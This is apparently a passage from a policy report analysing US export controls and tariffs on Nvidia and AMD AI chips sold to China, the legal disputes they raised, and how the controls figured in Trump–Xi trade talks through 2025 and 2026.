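Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, had supported the April restriction. In his July 18 letter to Lutnick, he objected to its reversal and asked for a briefing by August 8, Reuters (2025) reported. Huang visited the White House on the day of that deadline.

Moolenaar's letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP addressed the supercomputer risk, citing reports that the Chinese company Tencent had used H20s to train an AI model called Hunyuan-Large. BIS restricts supplying chips to a Chinese supercomputer, which it defines partly by a speed of 200 petaflops, or 200,000 trillion operations a second. About 4,550 H20s would reach that speed, according to the letter. That is about 44 trillion operations a second per chip, well below the H20's 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, because the 200-petaflop threshold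 counts 32-bit operations, which the chip does more slowly.

Moolenaar thought Tencent's project had "almost certainly" needed a cluster of that size, which he inferred from the scale of the model. BIS's definition also requires the computing power to sit within a limited space, so a company could use thousands of H20s at several sites without legally building a supercomputer. Still, 4,550 chips is a small fraction of the billions of dollars' worth of H20s that Nvidia hoped to sell. If the April concern was sound, the July licenses needed strict limits on who could buy the chips and how many they could buy.

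Democrats were more concerned with how the administration had made the decision. In late July, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois and Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrats on the House China and Foreign Affairs committees, told Lutnick they no longer had confidence that the administration was following the interagency process Congress set out in ECRA. A group of former national security officials called the resumption of sales a "strategic misstep", according to WorldECR's *US lawmakers, former officials slam Trump’s use of AI chip controls* (2025). On July 28 five Democratic senators, including Warren and the minority leader, Chuck Schumer, wrote to Lutnick expressing "grave concern".

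Trump's announcement of the 15 percent share also raised the issue of legal authority. Moolenaar said there were "questions about the legal basis" and warned against a precedent that would give the government an incentive to license sales. Krishnamoorthi asked what authority the administration had to make revenue sharing a condition of export licenses. He argued that the government should prohibit sales that threaten national security, and that by charging for them, it signaled to allies and China that American security principles were negotiable.

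On August 15 the five senators, joined by Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, asked Trump to reverse the decision. Their letter quoted ECRA's fee ban, cited the Constitution, and said the deal "blatantly violates the purpose of export control laws", according to The Hill's *Senate Democrats urge Trump to walk back Nvidia, AMD deal*. The senators also argued that the chips could strengthen China's military. Nvidia told CNBC that the H20 would not enhance anyone's military capabilities, according to AIChief's *Top Democrats warn Trump over AI chip sales to China* (2025).

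In public, Trump and his allies mostly argued that the H20 was obsolete and that the country should benefit when American companies do well abroad. These arguments are hard to reconcile. If the H20 posed no risk, there was no security reason to require a license, and so nothing for Nvidia to pay for. If it did pose a risk, taking 15 percent of the revenue did not reduce it. The revenue could justify the sales only if the risk was real but small enough to accept for about $1 billion a quarter, and officials did not argue that it was.

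Trump also suggested that he might want 30 to 50 percent for a weakened version of Blackwell. At those rates, the government would earn the most from the sales it had the strongest reasons to refuse. Bessent presented the revenue-sharing arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China. In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service listed a law against profit sharing among Congress's options.

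## The H200 licenses and the 25 percent tariff

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the U.S. government would take 25 percent. He had earlier accepted 15 percent on the much weaker H20. He wrote that Xi had "responded positively", according to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*. He said the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other American chip companies. He did not specify what the 25 percent would be a share of, and the Congressional Research Service described it as a share of "an unspecified sum of money".

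The administration put this deal in writing, which it had never done for the H20. Two documents took effect on January 15, 2026: a BIS rule that opened a path to licenses for the H200 and similar chips, and a presidential proclamation that placed a 25 percent tariff on those chips when they enter the United States. The rule does not mention the payment, and there is no reference to China in the proclamation.

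### Which sales qualify

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, officials review an application case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP doesn't measure memory bandwidth. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits. According to the rule's summary, the policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule.

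Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. The law firm Covington (2026) pointed out that shipments of the same chips from other countries still face a presumption of denial. Sales to a Chinese company's data center outside China face the same presumption. Nvidia is therefore unlikely to get a license to send an H200 straight from the factory in Taiwan to a customer in Shanghai.

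An applicant must also supply a set of certifications or promise to supply them before export. Otherwise, officials go back to the presumption of denial. BIS and the other departments can still refuse an application that meets every condition.

### What the exporter certifies

The applicant reports how many of the chips it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there. It also lists the chip's main specifications, including its TPP, memory bandwidth and peak power consumption, and explains any changes since launch.

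The applicant must then show that the exports will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that the Chinese order will not divert foundry capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. A foundry is a factory that makes chips for other companies, as TSMC in Taiwan does for Nvidia.

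BIS can check the claim about delays against Nvidia's order book. The foundry claim is much harder to check because it depends on what TSMC would have made without the Chinese order. In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Dong (2026) argued that the H200 uses the same TSMC manufacturing processes as Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, and that TSMC has little spare capacity. If she is right, Nvidia could honestly certify H200s already in stock, but it would struggle to justify making new ones for China.

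The rule also limits the combined TPP of chips exported to China and Macau to 50 percent of the combined TPP of the same chips shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the chip's launch to the date of the application. For a single model, this limits the number of units. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American users, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

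The cap is half of a chip's American sales, including past sales, so China's allowance was already substantial when the rule took effect. It will stop growing once American buyers have moved on to newer chips. Nvidia could not use this route for a chip designed only for China, because that chip would have no American sales. But each product has its own cap, so the MI325X has a separate allowance, and Huawei's output does not count. Moolenaar's proposal to hold China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's would have counted every chip.

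The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Companies on the Entity List may not take part in the sale, and neither they nor military users may have remote access to the chips.

A Chinese cloud company can rent its chips to remote users, so the license rules cover those users too. The applicant must obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures (how it checks who its customers are) and give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia and five other countries. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement to pass model weights trained on them to users not listed on the license. The application must also describe the physical security at the buyer's site.

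Most of this information comes from the buyer, and Nvidia passes it on. Nvidia cannot see whether a company in China has copied model weights for someone else. Nvidia resisted some of these terms, including the know-your-customer provisions, but in February 2026 Lutnick said the company had to comply (Tahir, 2026, *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms*).

An independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, be free of Chinese control, and earn nothing from the export except its testing fee. It may test a sample it chooses. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Case-by-case review is then suspended for exporters using that laboratory until they find another.

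The White House had called this laboratory testing a "security review". Under the rule, the laboratory confirms that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity do not exceed the figures in the application. The testing would catch an exporter that shipped a more powerful chip than it declared, but it cannot show who will use the chips. A laboratory in Taiwan could make the same measurements, but the rule requires testing in the "customs territory of the United States".

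The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to doubts about verification by stating in the rule that it would "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it chose. It said the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities below America's and protect the supply of chips to American buyers. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that sales under "controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. That argument depends on how well the controls work. BIS can verify the chip's performance and the number sold fairly well from American records and tests, but it has much less evidence about what happens in a Chinese data center.

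### The tariff and its exemptions

The proclamation relies on Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product if the commerce secretary finds that they threaten national security. Lutnick opened an investigation into chips in April 2025 and reported to Trump on December 22, two weeks after Trump announced the H200 deal. The report was still not public in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

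In the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), Trump accepted Lutnick's finding that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips. The country uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs. Trump ordered further trade negotiations, raised the possibility of broad chip tariffs later, and immediately imposed a 25 percent tariff on a "very narrow category" of chips.

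The tariff covers chips, and products containing them, that fall into either of two ranges:

| TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

These ranges are much narrower than the limits in the BIS rule and closely match the products in Trump's deal. Nvidia's older H100, for example, has about the same TPP as the H200 but slower memory, so it falls outside the tariff even though it meets the performance limits for case-by-case review.

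Chips within these ranges can still enter duty-free for almost any use in the United States. Trump exempted chips for data centers, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. Lutnick can exempt other uses that he decides will strengthen the American technology supply chain. The importer of a $100,000 shipment of covered chips therefore owes either $25,000 or nothing, depending on the declared use, as a customs broker explained in Joffroy's *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero*.

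White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) says the tariff applies to chips "not intended for use in the United States". This is nearly right, but the data-center exemption covers only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so an established company putting H200s into a small data center might have to pay the tariff unless it qualified for another exemption.

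### From Taiwan to a Chinese customer

Without the testing requirement, the tariff would raise almost nothing from sales to China. BIS will license an H200 for China on the easier terms only if an American laboratory tests it and the exporter ships it from the United States, so the chip has to enter the country and is subject to the tariff. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a buyer in Europe is not, because it never enters the United States.

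Importers have two usual ways to avoid duty on goods that only pass through the country. One is drawback, a refund of the duty when they re-export the goods, but the proclamation rules it out. The other is a foreign trade zone, a secure site where a company can hold goods without paying duty until they enter the American market. These zones count as outside the customs territory for duty purposes, so testing chips there does not satisfy the BIS rule. The proclamation also requires chips that enter a zone to keep their status as foreign goods subject to the tariff.

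ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is one of ten Chinese companies that Washington approved to buy H200s, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Suppose it orders 1,000. Nvidia submits the order and the certifications to BIS, which grants a license. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them into the United States and pays a 25 percent tariff on their declared value. The laboratory tests a sample, Nvidia files the results with BIS, and the chips leave for China.

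ByteDance still needs permission from the Chinese government. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that Beijing was approving deliveries individually and that each buyer had to keep most of the chips allowed under its American license outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Republic World.

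### What the government collects

The 25 percent tariff applies to the value of the chips when they enter the United States, which may be well below what the Chinese customer pays. Trump, however, said the government was getting "25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value", as Dong quotes him. On another occasion he spoke of "making 25% of the sale of those chips", according to Ferreira in *Trump introduces 25% tariff on export of chips*.

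To value imported goods, customs officials usually start from the price in the sale that brings them into the United States. That price includes Nvidia's profit if the sale is the one to ByteDance, but not if it is the one between Nvidia and its manufacturers. Neither the proclamation nor the filing guidance in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) specifies which sale sets the value of an H200.

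The government's share of the sale price is 25 percent multiplied by the import value and divided by the sale price. The figures below are illustrative and assume that ByteDance pays $30,000 a chip:

| Import value per chip | Tariff per chip | Tariff on 1,000 chips | Share of the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $7,500 | $7.5 million | 25 percent |
| $18,000 | $4,500 | $4.5 million | 15 percent |
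| $10,000 | $2,500 | $2.5 million | about 8 percent |

The government receives a quarter of the sale price only if the import value equals the sale price. If the import value is below 60 percent of the sale price, the government collects a smaller share than the 15 percent Trump settled for on the H20.

The tariff on Nvidia's actual sales is similarly uncertain. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-center products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter ending October 25, 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not disclose how much of the total came from the H200. If all of these products were H200s, the tariff would be $600 million if the import value equaled the sale price, or $200 million if it were a third of the sale price.

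The tariff also shifts a risk to the companies. Under the H20 deal, Nvidia would have owed 15 percent only on the chips it sold. But it owes the tariff when the chips enter the United States, and gets no refund if Beijing then blocks the delivery. In the example of 1,000 chips, Nvidia could pay $7.5 million in tariffs and receive no revenue.

### Whether the tariff fixes the legal problems

The 25 percent tariff has a firmer legal basis than the 15 percent share. It has a published rate, an agency to collect it and a statute that authorizes tariffs. In 1976 the Supreme Court allowed a president to charge license fees on imports under Section 232. In February 2026 the Court ruled that the emergency powers act did not authorize tariffs, and it contrasted that act with Section 232, which does.

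It is less clear that Section 232 authorizes this tariff. The Congressional Research Service explains the objection that the tariff is not meant to reduce imports, since the chips enter the country only because BIS requires the test. On this view, the administration is "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", when the law allows it to impose tariffs to adjust imports. Lutnick's findings about America's dependence on foreign chips have little to do with chips that stay only for laboratory testing.

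Supporters of the tariff can reply that it may also apply to some chips for domestic use, and that Nvidia could avoid it by making its China-bound chips in the United States. They can add that courts have usually deferred to presidents on Section 232, although the Supreme Court's 2024 Loper Bright decision may weaken that deference. The 100-megawatt threshold gives the government a plausible example of a domestic buyer that would have to pay. But the argument about American production is weak for now because, as Fritz (2026) notes in *The Import Tariff That Acts Like an Export Tax*, no American factory can make the H200 or the MI325X.

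The tariff may also conflict with ECRA's ban on fees charged "in connection with" a license application. The administration can argue that customs officials collect the money under a different law, and that applicants BIS rejects pay nothing. Dong, of the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, replies that the government has only moved collection from the licensing office to the border. The timing supports her, because Trump announced the sales and the payment together and both documents took effect on the same day. A court could still accept the government's narrower reading of the ban.

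The new arrangement may have weakened the government's position under the Export Clause, which forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. The government's best defense of the H20 deal was that the chips went from Taiwan to China without entering an American state. But under the testing rule, every licensed H200 ships to China from the United States.

The government now has to argue that it taxes the chips as imports when they arrive. The Supreme Court's exception for general taxes does not cover a tax on goods "because of their intended exportation". The tariff is 25 percent on an H200 bound for ByteDance and zero on an identical chip bound for a large American data center. That difference is strong evidence that the destination triggers the tax, but the exemptions are broad enough that it is uncertain how a court would rule. The administration does not appear to have defended the tariff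 as a user fee.

Fritz concludes that the arrangement has the economic effect of an export tax without the legal form of one. He warns that the government could do the same with other products by requiring them to be tested in the United States before export and taxing them when they arrive for testing. His main examples are medicines and critical minerals.

An importer that pays the tariff can show a court a concrete loss, which Nvidia could not do in August 2025. But Nvidia publicly welcomed the new arrangement as "a thoughtful balance", and it could still lose its licenses if it won in court. Dong suggests other plaintiffs, including Chinese chipmakers, cloud companies and American customers whose orders are delayed. She reasons that Trump would not have allowed the licenses without the payments, so these companies could blame the payments for any harm the licenses cause them.

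The tariff and the BIS rule are in separate documents, which weakens that argument. A court could strike down the tariff and leave the rule in force, and Huawei would then face the same competition from Nvidia as before. Dong's argument that states could sue avoids this problem. California taxes Nvidia's income, so a tariff that reduces that income also reduces the state's revenue, whatever happens to the licenses.

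Congress could settle the statutory questions by amending Section 232 or ECRA, but it could not authorize an export tax. Trump could also change the legal situation by extending the tariff to chips used in the United States. Under the proclamation, Lutnick was to report on the market for data-center chips by July 1, 2026, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. As of late August, the administration had not published that review and the data-center exemption remained in place, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

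In September Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. If American data centers also had to pay a tariff on chips, the H200 tariff would look much more like an ordinary import tariff. If Nvidia qualified for an exemption that covered only its domestic sales, the company's chips for China would still be the only ones subject to a tariff.

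## Export controls in the Trump–Xi trade talks

American negotiators traditionally kept national security export controls out of trade talks, above all with China. The Trump administration gave up that practice in 2025. It lifted curbs on chip-design software and suspended an expansion of its blacklist, and in return sought easier access to Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. In a July 2025 post quoted by Export Compliance Daily, Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make the controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded."

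### Geneva and London

In early 2025 Trump imposed new tariffs on Chinese goods, raising them in several steps to 145 percent, and China raised its own to 125 percent. In April China also began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths. Carmakers and weapons makers depend on rare-earth magnets, and China refines most of the world's rare earths, so it could stop foreign production lines by delaying the licenses.

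At talks in Geneva in May, each side agreed to cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days, according to Bessent's remarks in the White House's *ART OF THE DEAL* (2025). That left the new American duties at 30 percent and the Chinese duties at 10 percent. In August the administration extended the arrangement to November 10, 2025, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The Geneva statement committed China to lifting the countermeasures it had taken since early April, but it did not mention American chip controls.

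The two sides soon clashed over rare earths, because American officials thought China was approving export licenses too slowly. In late May, BIS sent letters requiring Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the dominant makers of chip-design software, to get licenses for sales to China. Engineers use this software to lay out a chip's billions of transistors and check the design before manufacturing. Nearly every chip designer needs it, so the curbs threatened China's whole design industry, including the companies trying to replace Nvidia.

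Officials met again in London in June. Afterwards the United States announced that it would lift some export controls in return for easier access to certain rare earths. Lutnick said Washington had imposed some measures because the metals were not arriving, and would remove them as supplies resumed. In early July the three software companies said BIS had withdrawn its letters, about six weeks after sending them. BIS had imposed the curbs without publishing a rule, so it did not need to revoke one.

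In July, Bessent similarly called the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip" and said the administration had used it in both Geneva and London. A month earlier, he had told Congress that the London agreement was not a quid pro quo. Asked again in July, he said, "I think it was all part of a mosaic", in which each country had things the other wanted. Sacks also said that month that the H20 decision was part of the overall trade negotiation.

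The dates support this account better for the software than for the H20. BIS restricted the software during a dispute over rare earths and lifted the restriction once the dispute was settled. It had restricted the H20 a month before the Geneva talks, with no end date. Officials may have intended the H20 restriction as leverage from the start, or they may have imposed it because of the supercomputer risk and used it as leverage later. Bessent's statement is consistent with either explanation.

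Neither government published the London agreement, so it is also unclear whether the H20 was part of it or a separate decision a month later. Either way, Padilla expected US allies to ask why they should restrict their own sales of chipmaking equipment to China, as the United States wants, if Washington was prepared to trade its controls away.

### The affiliates rule and China's reply

The Entity List names companies individually, so a listed company could often keep buying American goods through an unlisted subsidiary. On September 29, 2025, BIS announced the affiliates rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. The rule was similar to the ownership test the Treasury Department uses for financial sanctions.

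The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains when a company is restricted because of who owns it. BIS adds together the stakes of listed firms, so a company is restricted if one listed firm owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent. Restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If Huawei owned half of company A, and A owned half of company B, then B would be restricted even though Huawei's effective stake in it would be only 25 percent.

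The rule extended export controls to about 20,000 Chinese firms, according to Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms Suspended in U.S.-China Deal* (2025). It changed little for the most powerful AI chips, because selling them to any company headquartered in China already required a license. It mainly affected the parts, software and ordinary chips that unlisted subsidiaries could previously buy without a license.

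BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would save exporters only 245 license applications, a small number compared with 20,000 firms. But that figure understates the trade at stake, because many suppliers will drop a customer rather than apply for a license they expect BIS to refuse.

China answered on October 9 with much broader controls on rare earths. They applied worldwide, even to some goods that foreign companies made outside China with small amounts of Chinese material. American controls similarly cover some foreign-made goods. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese imports, and both sides sent negotiators to Kuala Lumpur in late October.

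### Two accounts of Busan

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, and confirmed what their negotiators had worked out. The core of the trade truce was an exchange in which the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year and China did the same with its October 9 controls. Bloomberg's *US Delays 50% Sanctions Rule for China's Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025) described the affiliates rule as an attempt to stop companies such as Huawei from getting around sanctions, so the United States had suspended a measure aimed at China's leading designer of AI chips in exchange for rare earths.

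The law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025) pointed out that Bessent announced the suspension of the affiliates rule in a television interview, although BIS wrote the rule. The BIS document suspending it does not mention China or rare earths. The suspension applied to every country, so the concession to Beijing also covered the affiliates of blacklisted firms in other countries.

In the same document, BIS set the rule's restrictions to return on November 10, 2026, unless it acted again. This gave Washington some leverage, since Beijing would have to bargain for each extension. China's commerce ministry said almost at once that the two countries would keep discussing what would follow the one-year pause, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025).

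The two governments' readouts, the official summaries that each publishes after a meeting, agree on that exchange but differ on how much else China had promised:

- On rare earths, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Busan claimed that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls. It said China would issue general licenses for American users and their suppliers, which would amount to removing the controls imposed since 2023. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, promised only to suspend the October 9 measures and to "study and refine specific plans".
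- On farm goods, the White House announced that China would buy 12 million metric tons of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years. The ministry reported a consensus on "expanding agricultural product trade" and gave no quantities.
- The White House listed an end to China's investigations of American chip companies. The ministry did not list it, but reported American "positive commitments" on investment that the White House left out.

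The two governments' differing accounts of what China agreed to on rare earths have caused the most trouble. China's April 2025 licensing requirement predated the October 9 measures, so Beijing could keep it and still do everything its ministry had announced. Continued licensing delays would break the agreement, according to the White House.

Washington also cut its fentanyl-related tariff by 10 percentage points and kept 24 points of its "reciprocal" tariff suspended. Trump had imposed both under the emergency powers act, so the Supreme Court's ruling of February 2026 removed their legal basis. He can impose tariffs under other laws, but those usually require an investigation or expire after a few months. The ruling therefore made export controls a larger part of what Washington could offer or threaten.

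Neither readout includes an American promise not to add export controls. In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to chips in foreign data centers. This broke no published term of the truce, but Beijing threatened countermeasures.

### Beijing and Washington

In May 2026 Trump made the first visit to Beijing by an American president since 2017. The main result was a Board of Trade, through which the two governments would manage trade in "non-sensitive goods", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit. A separate Board of Investment would discuss investment disputes. The limit to non-sensitive goods kept chips out of the Board of Trade, the only standing body the leaders had created for trade.

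China agreed to an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and, according to the American side, at least $17 billion a year of farm goods through 2028, on top of the soybeans. The White House also said China would "address" American concerns about shortages of rare earths, naming yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. A Chinese diplomat quoted by Eastern Mirror spoke only of studying ways to deal with supply problems. Washington raised the metals again seven months after Busan, which suggests that the earlier promise had not produced normal supplies.

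Xi came to Washington in late September, and the two leaders extended the truce by two months, from November 10, 2026 to January 10, 2027. They also kept working on a plan for each country to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods, mostly products such as farm goods and holiday decorations. The White House announced that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of coal in 2027 and 2028. According to CBS News, it also said the aim on rare earths was to return shipments to "appropriate levels", which implies that they were still too low.

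The tariff cuts have been slow to arrive. The White House said in September that the Board of Trade had begun operating, but China's commerce ministry said the board first met on November 13, by video. Six days later, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they had a "30-for-30" deal, but neither side announced when the cuts would start. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told CNA that China wanted lower American tariffs on its consumer goods before it committed to more purchases. She asked how the two countries could discuss a broader deal if they could not deliver on this small one.

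BIS carried out the extension with a new rule on November 5, four days before the suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end. BIS gave no substantive reason, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), but the new end date matches the end of the truce. In effect, the bureau that judges these companies' security risk was following the trade negotiators' schedule.

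### Shenzhen and the AI incident channel

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi had proposed that phrase in May, and the White House had adopted it. Beijing gave no details or timetable for the plan. The White House had published no readout by the time the first analyses appeared, so the early official record of the meeting comes from China.

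The leaders spent more time on AI safety than on AI chips, at least in public. In September they had agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other's governments to AI incidents, and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Trade negotiators had prepared for this by holding talks on AI a few days before Xi arrived, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The White House said both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence" and that the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Beijing's account of the Shenzhen talks still used "artificial intelligence".

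On November 10 Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents.

The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, where Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. But neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December, so the leaders' conversation may be all that took place. The channel for notifying each other of incidents is no further along. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to "explore"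 such a channel and said its scope and operation were still unclear. The governments have not explained what would count as an incident, which offices would send and receive the alerts, or whether an accident at a private company would qualify.

Trump's position shifted within two days. On November 19 he told APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. On November 20, back at the White House, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us", but he gave no details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. A promise to a single rival fits his dislike of international rules better than a treaty would, but this one had no text, date or negotiator.

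Guo thought real talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Beijing could see an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to. Bessent helped draft the November chip curbs and was also the official describing the safety dialogue, which makes it hard to separate the two subjects.

### What each side gave and kept

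The table covers the main exchanges. Its descriptions of China's 2025 and 2026 promises come largely from White House accounts, so the assessments of China in the last column rest partly on terms it has not publicly accepted.

| Round | United States gave | China gave | For how long | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2025 | Tariffs cut by 115 points | Tariffs cut by 115 points; an end to recent countermeasures | 90 days, later extended to November 10, 2025 | Tariff cuts held; Washington complained about rare earths within weeks |
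| London, June 2025 | Curbs on chip-design software lifted; H20 licenses, by Bessent's account | Restrictions on some rare earths eased | No published end date | Washington lifted the software curbs by early July; China announced wider controls in October |
| Busan, October 2025 | Affiliates rule suspended; fentanyl tariff cut by 10 points | October 9 controls suspended; soybean purchases | One year from November 10, 2025; soybeans through 2028 | Both suspensions held; soybeans on track for 2026; rare-earth shipments still low |
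| Beijing, May 2026 | Board of Trade (joint) | 200 Boeing aircraft; $17 billion a year of farm goods; action on rare-earth shortages | Farm goods through 2028 | Board first met in November; China has bought only a fraction of the farm goods |
| Washington, September 2026 | Truce extended; tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods | The same; coal purchases | Truce to January 10, 2027; coal in 2027 and 2028 | Truce in force; no start date for the tariff cuts |
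| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Action plan (joint); AI guardrails, by Trump's account | The same | No dates | No details published |

The judgments on farm goods and rare earths come from *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), which also reports that rare-earth shipments remained far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. China also suspended its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers use. The suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, about six weeks before the rest of the truce, according to NDTV.

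The United States has a better record than China of keeping its promises, partly because the two made different kinds of promises. BIS can suspend a rule in a day, and anyone can check whether it has. China's concession on rare earths depends on officials approving shipments one license at a time, so they can keep supplies tight without formally reversing anything. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said Beijing had learned not to deliver on a promise all at once and would do it "step by step". Delivering gradually leaves China something to withhold if Washington adopts new restrictions.

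Some of the shortfall may not have been deliberate, since farm purchases depend on prices and harvests and the year was not over. But Beijing controls rare-earth licenses directly, so low shipments a year after Busan are fairly strong evidence that it was using the licenses as leverage. The United States was using the affiliates rule similarly, keeping it suspended but ready to reinstate.

### Where AI chips came up

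The controls on the H20 and on chip-design software are the only American chip controls that officials have linked to a particular round of talks. Trump said after the Busan meeting that he and Xi had discussed chips but not Blackwell. He had told Xi about the H200 sales he announced in December 2025, but no Chinese promise accompanied the announcement. If Trump received something in return, neither government has disclosed it.

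The White House's account of the May summit did not mention chips, and neither did Trump's opening remarks or Beijing's readout in Shenzhen. Officials may still have discussed them. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, was at the Beijing and Washington summits. In Shenzhen, Xi said that disagreements the two countries could not resolve immediately should be "managed constructively", which NDTV took as a veiled reference to the new chip curbs.

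The performance thresholds that BIS set in 2022 and 2023 do not appear in any of the published agreements. The administration eased them for the H200 in a separate regulation that does not mention a bargain with China. On November 20 Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, KJZZ reported. He did not say he had offered Xi either option.

Trump may also have made a concession by delaying new controls. American news outlets reported that he had put off tougher chip limits before the trip to Shenzhen, according to CNA. When reporters asked about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he replied, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." The Commerce Department did issue its rule on foreign data centers that week, so he had not frozen every new control. But when officials quietly postpone a limit, there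 is no public record of it, and Congress cannot easily tell whether the reason was diplomatic or technical.

Both governments had reasons to keep chips out of their readouts. American officials defend the controls as matters of national security, and a written exchange of chips for soybeans or rare earths would undercut that argument with Congress and allies. Beijing calls the controls illegitimate, so it has little interest in crediting Washington for easing them, and it also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Without a written agreement on chips, Trump can reverse a chip decision without breaking a commitment, but he also cannot point to anything China owes him for allowing H200 sales.

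Analysts disagreed after Shenzhen about who had gained from this arrangement. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, counted "the easing of the technology embargo" among China's gains and thought the United States had gained nothing strategically. Even Rogers Pay of Trivium China, another consultancy, thought keeping the truce was a significant step, given the midterm elections and Huang's resignation. Wang's judgment is hard to accept in full, because the truce did keep China's October controls from taking effect. Her view is better supported on the H200, for which no Chinese concession is visible.

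### The meeting planned for Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the Group of 20 (G20) summit at Trump's golf resort near Miami on December 14 and 15, 2026. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, that the American hosts had planned for months to use the summit for this meeting. Trump had told Fox News about two weeks earlier that Xi would attend.

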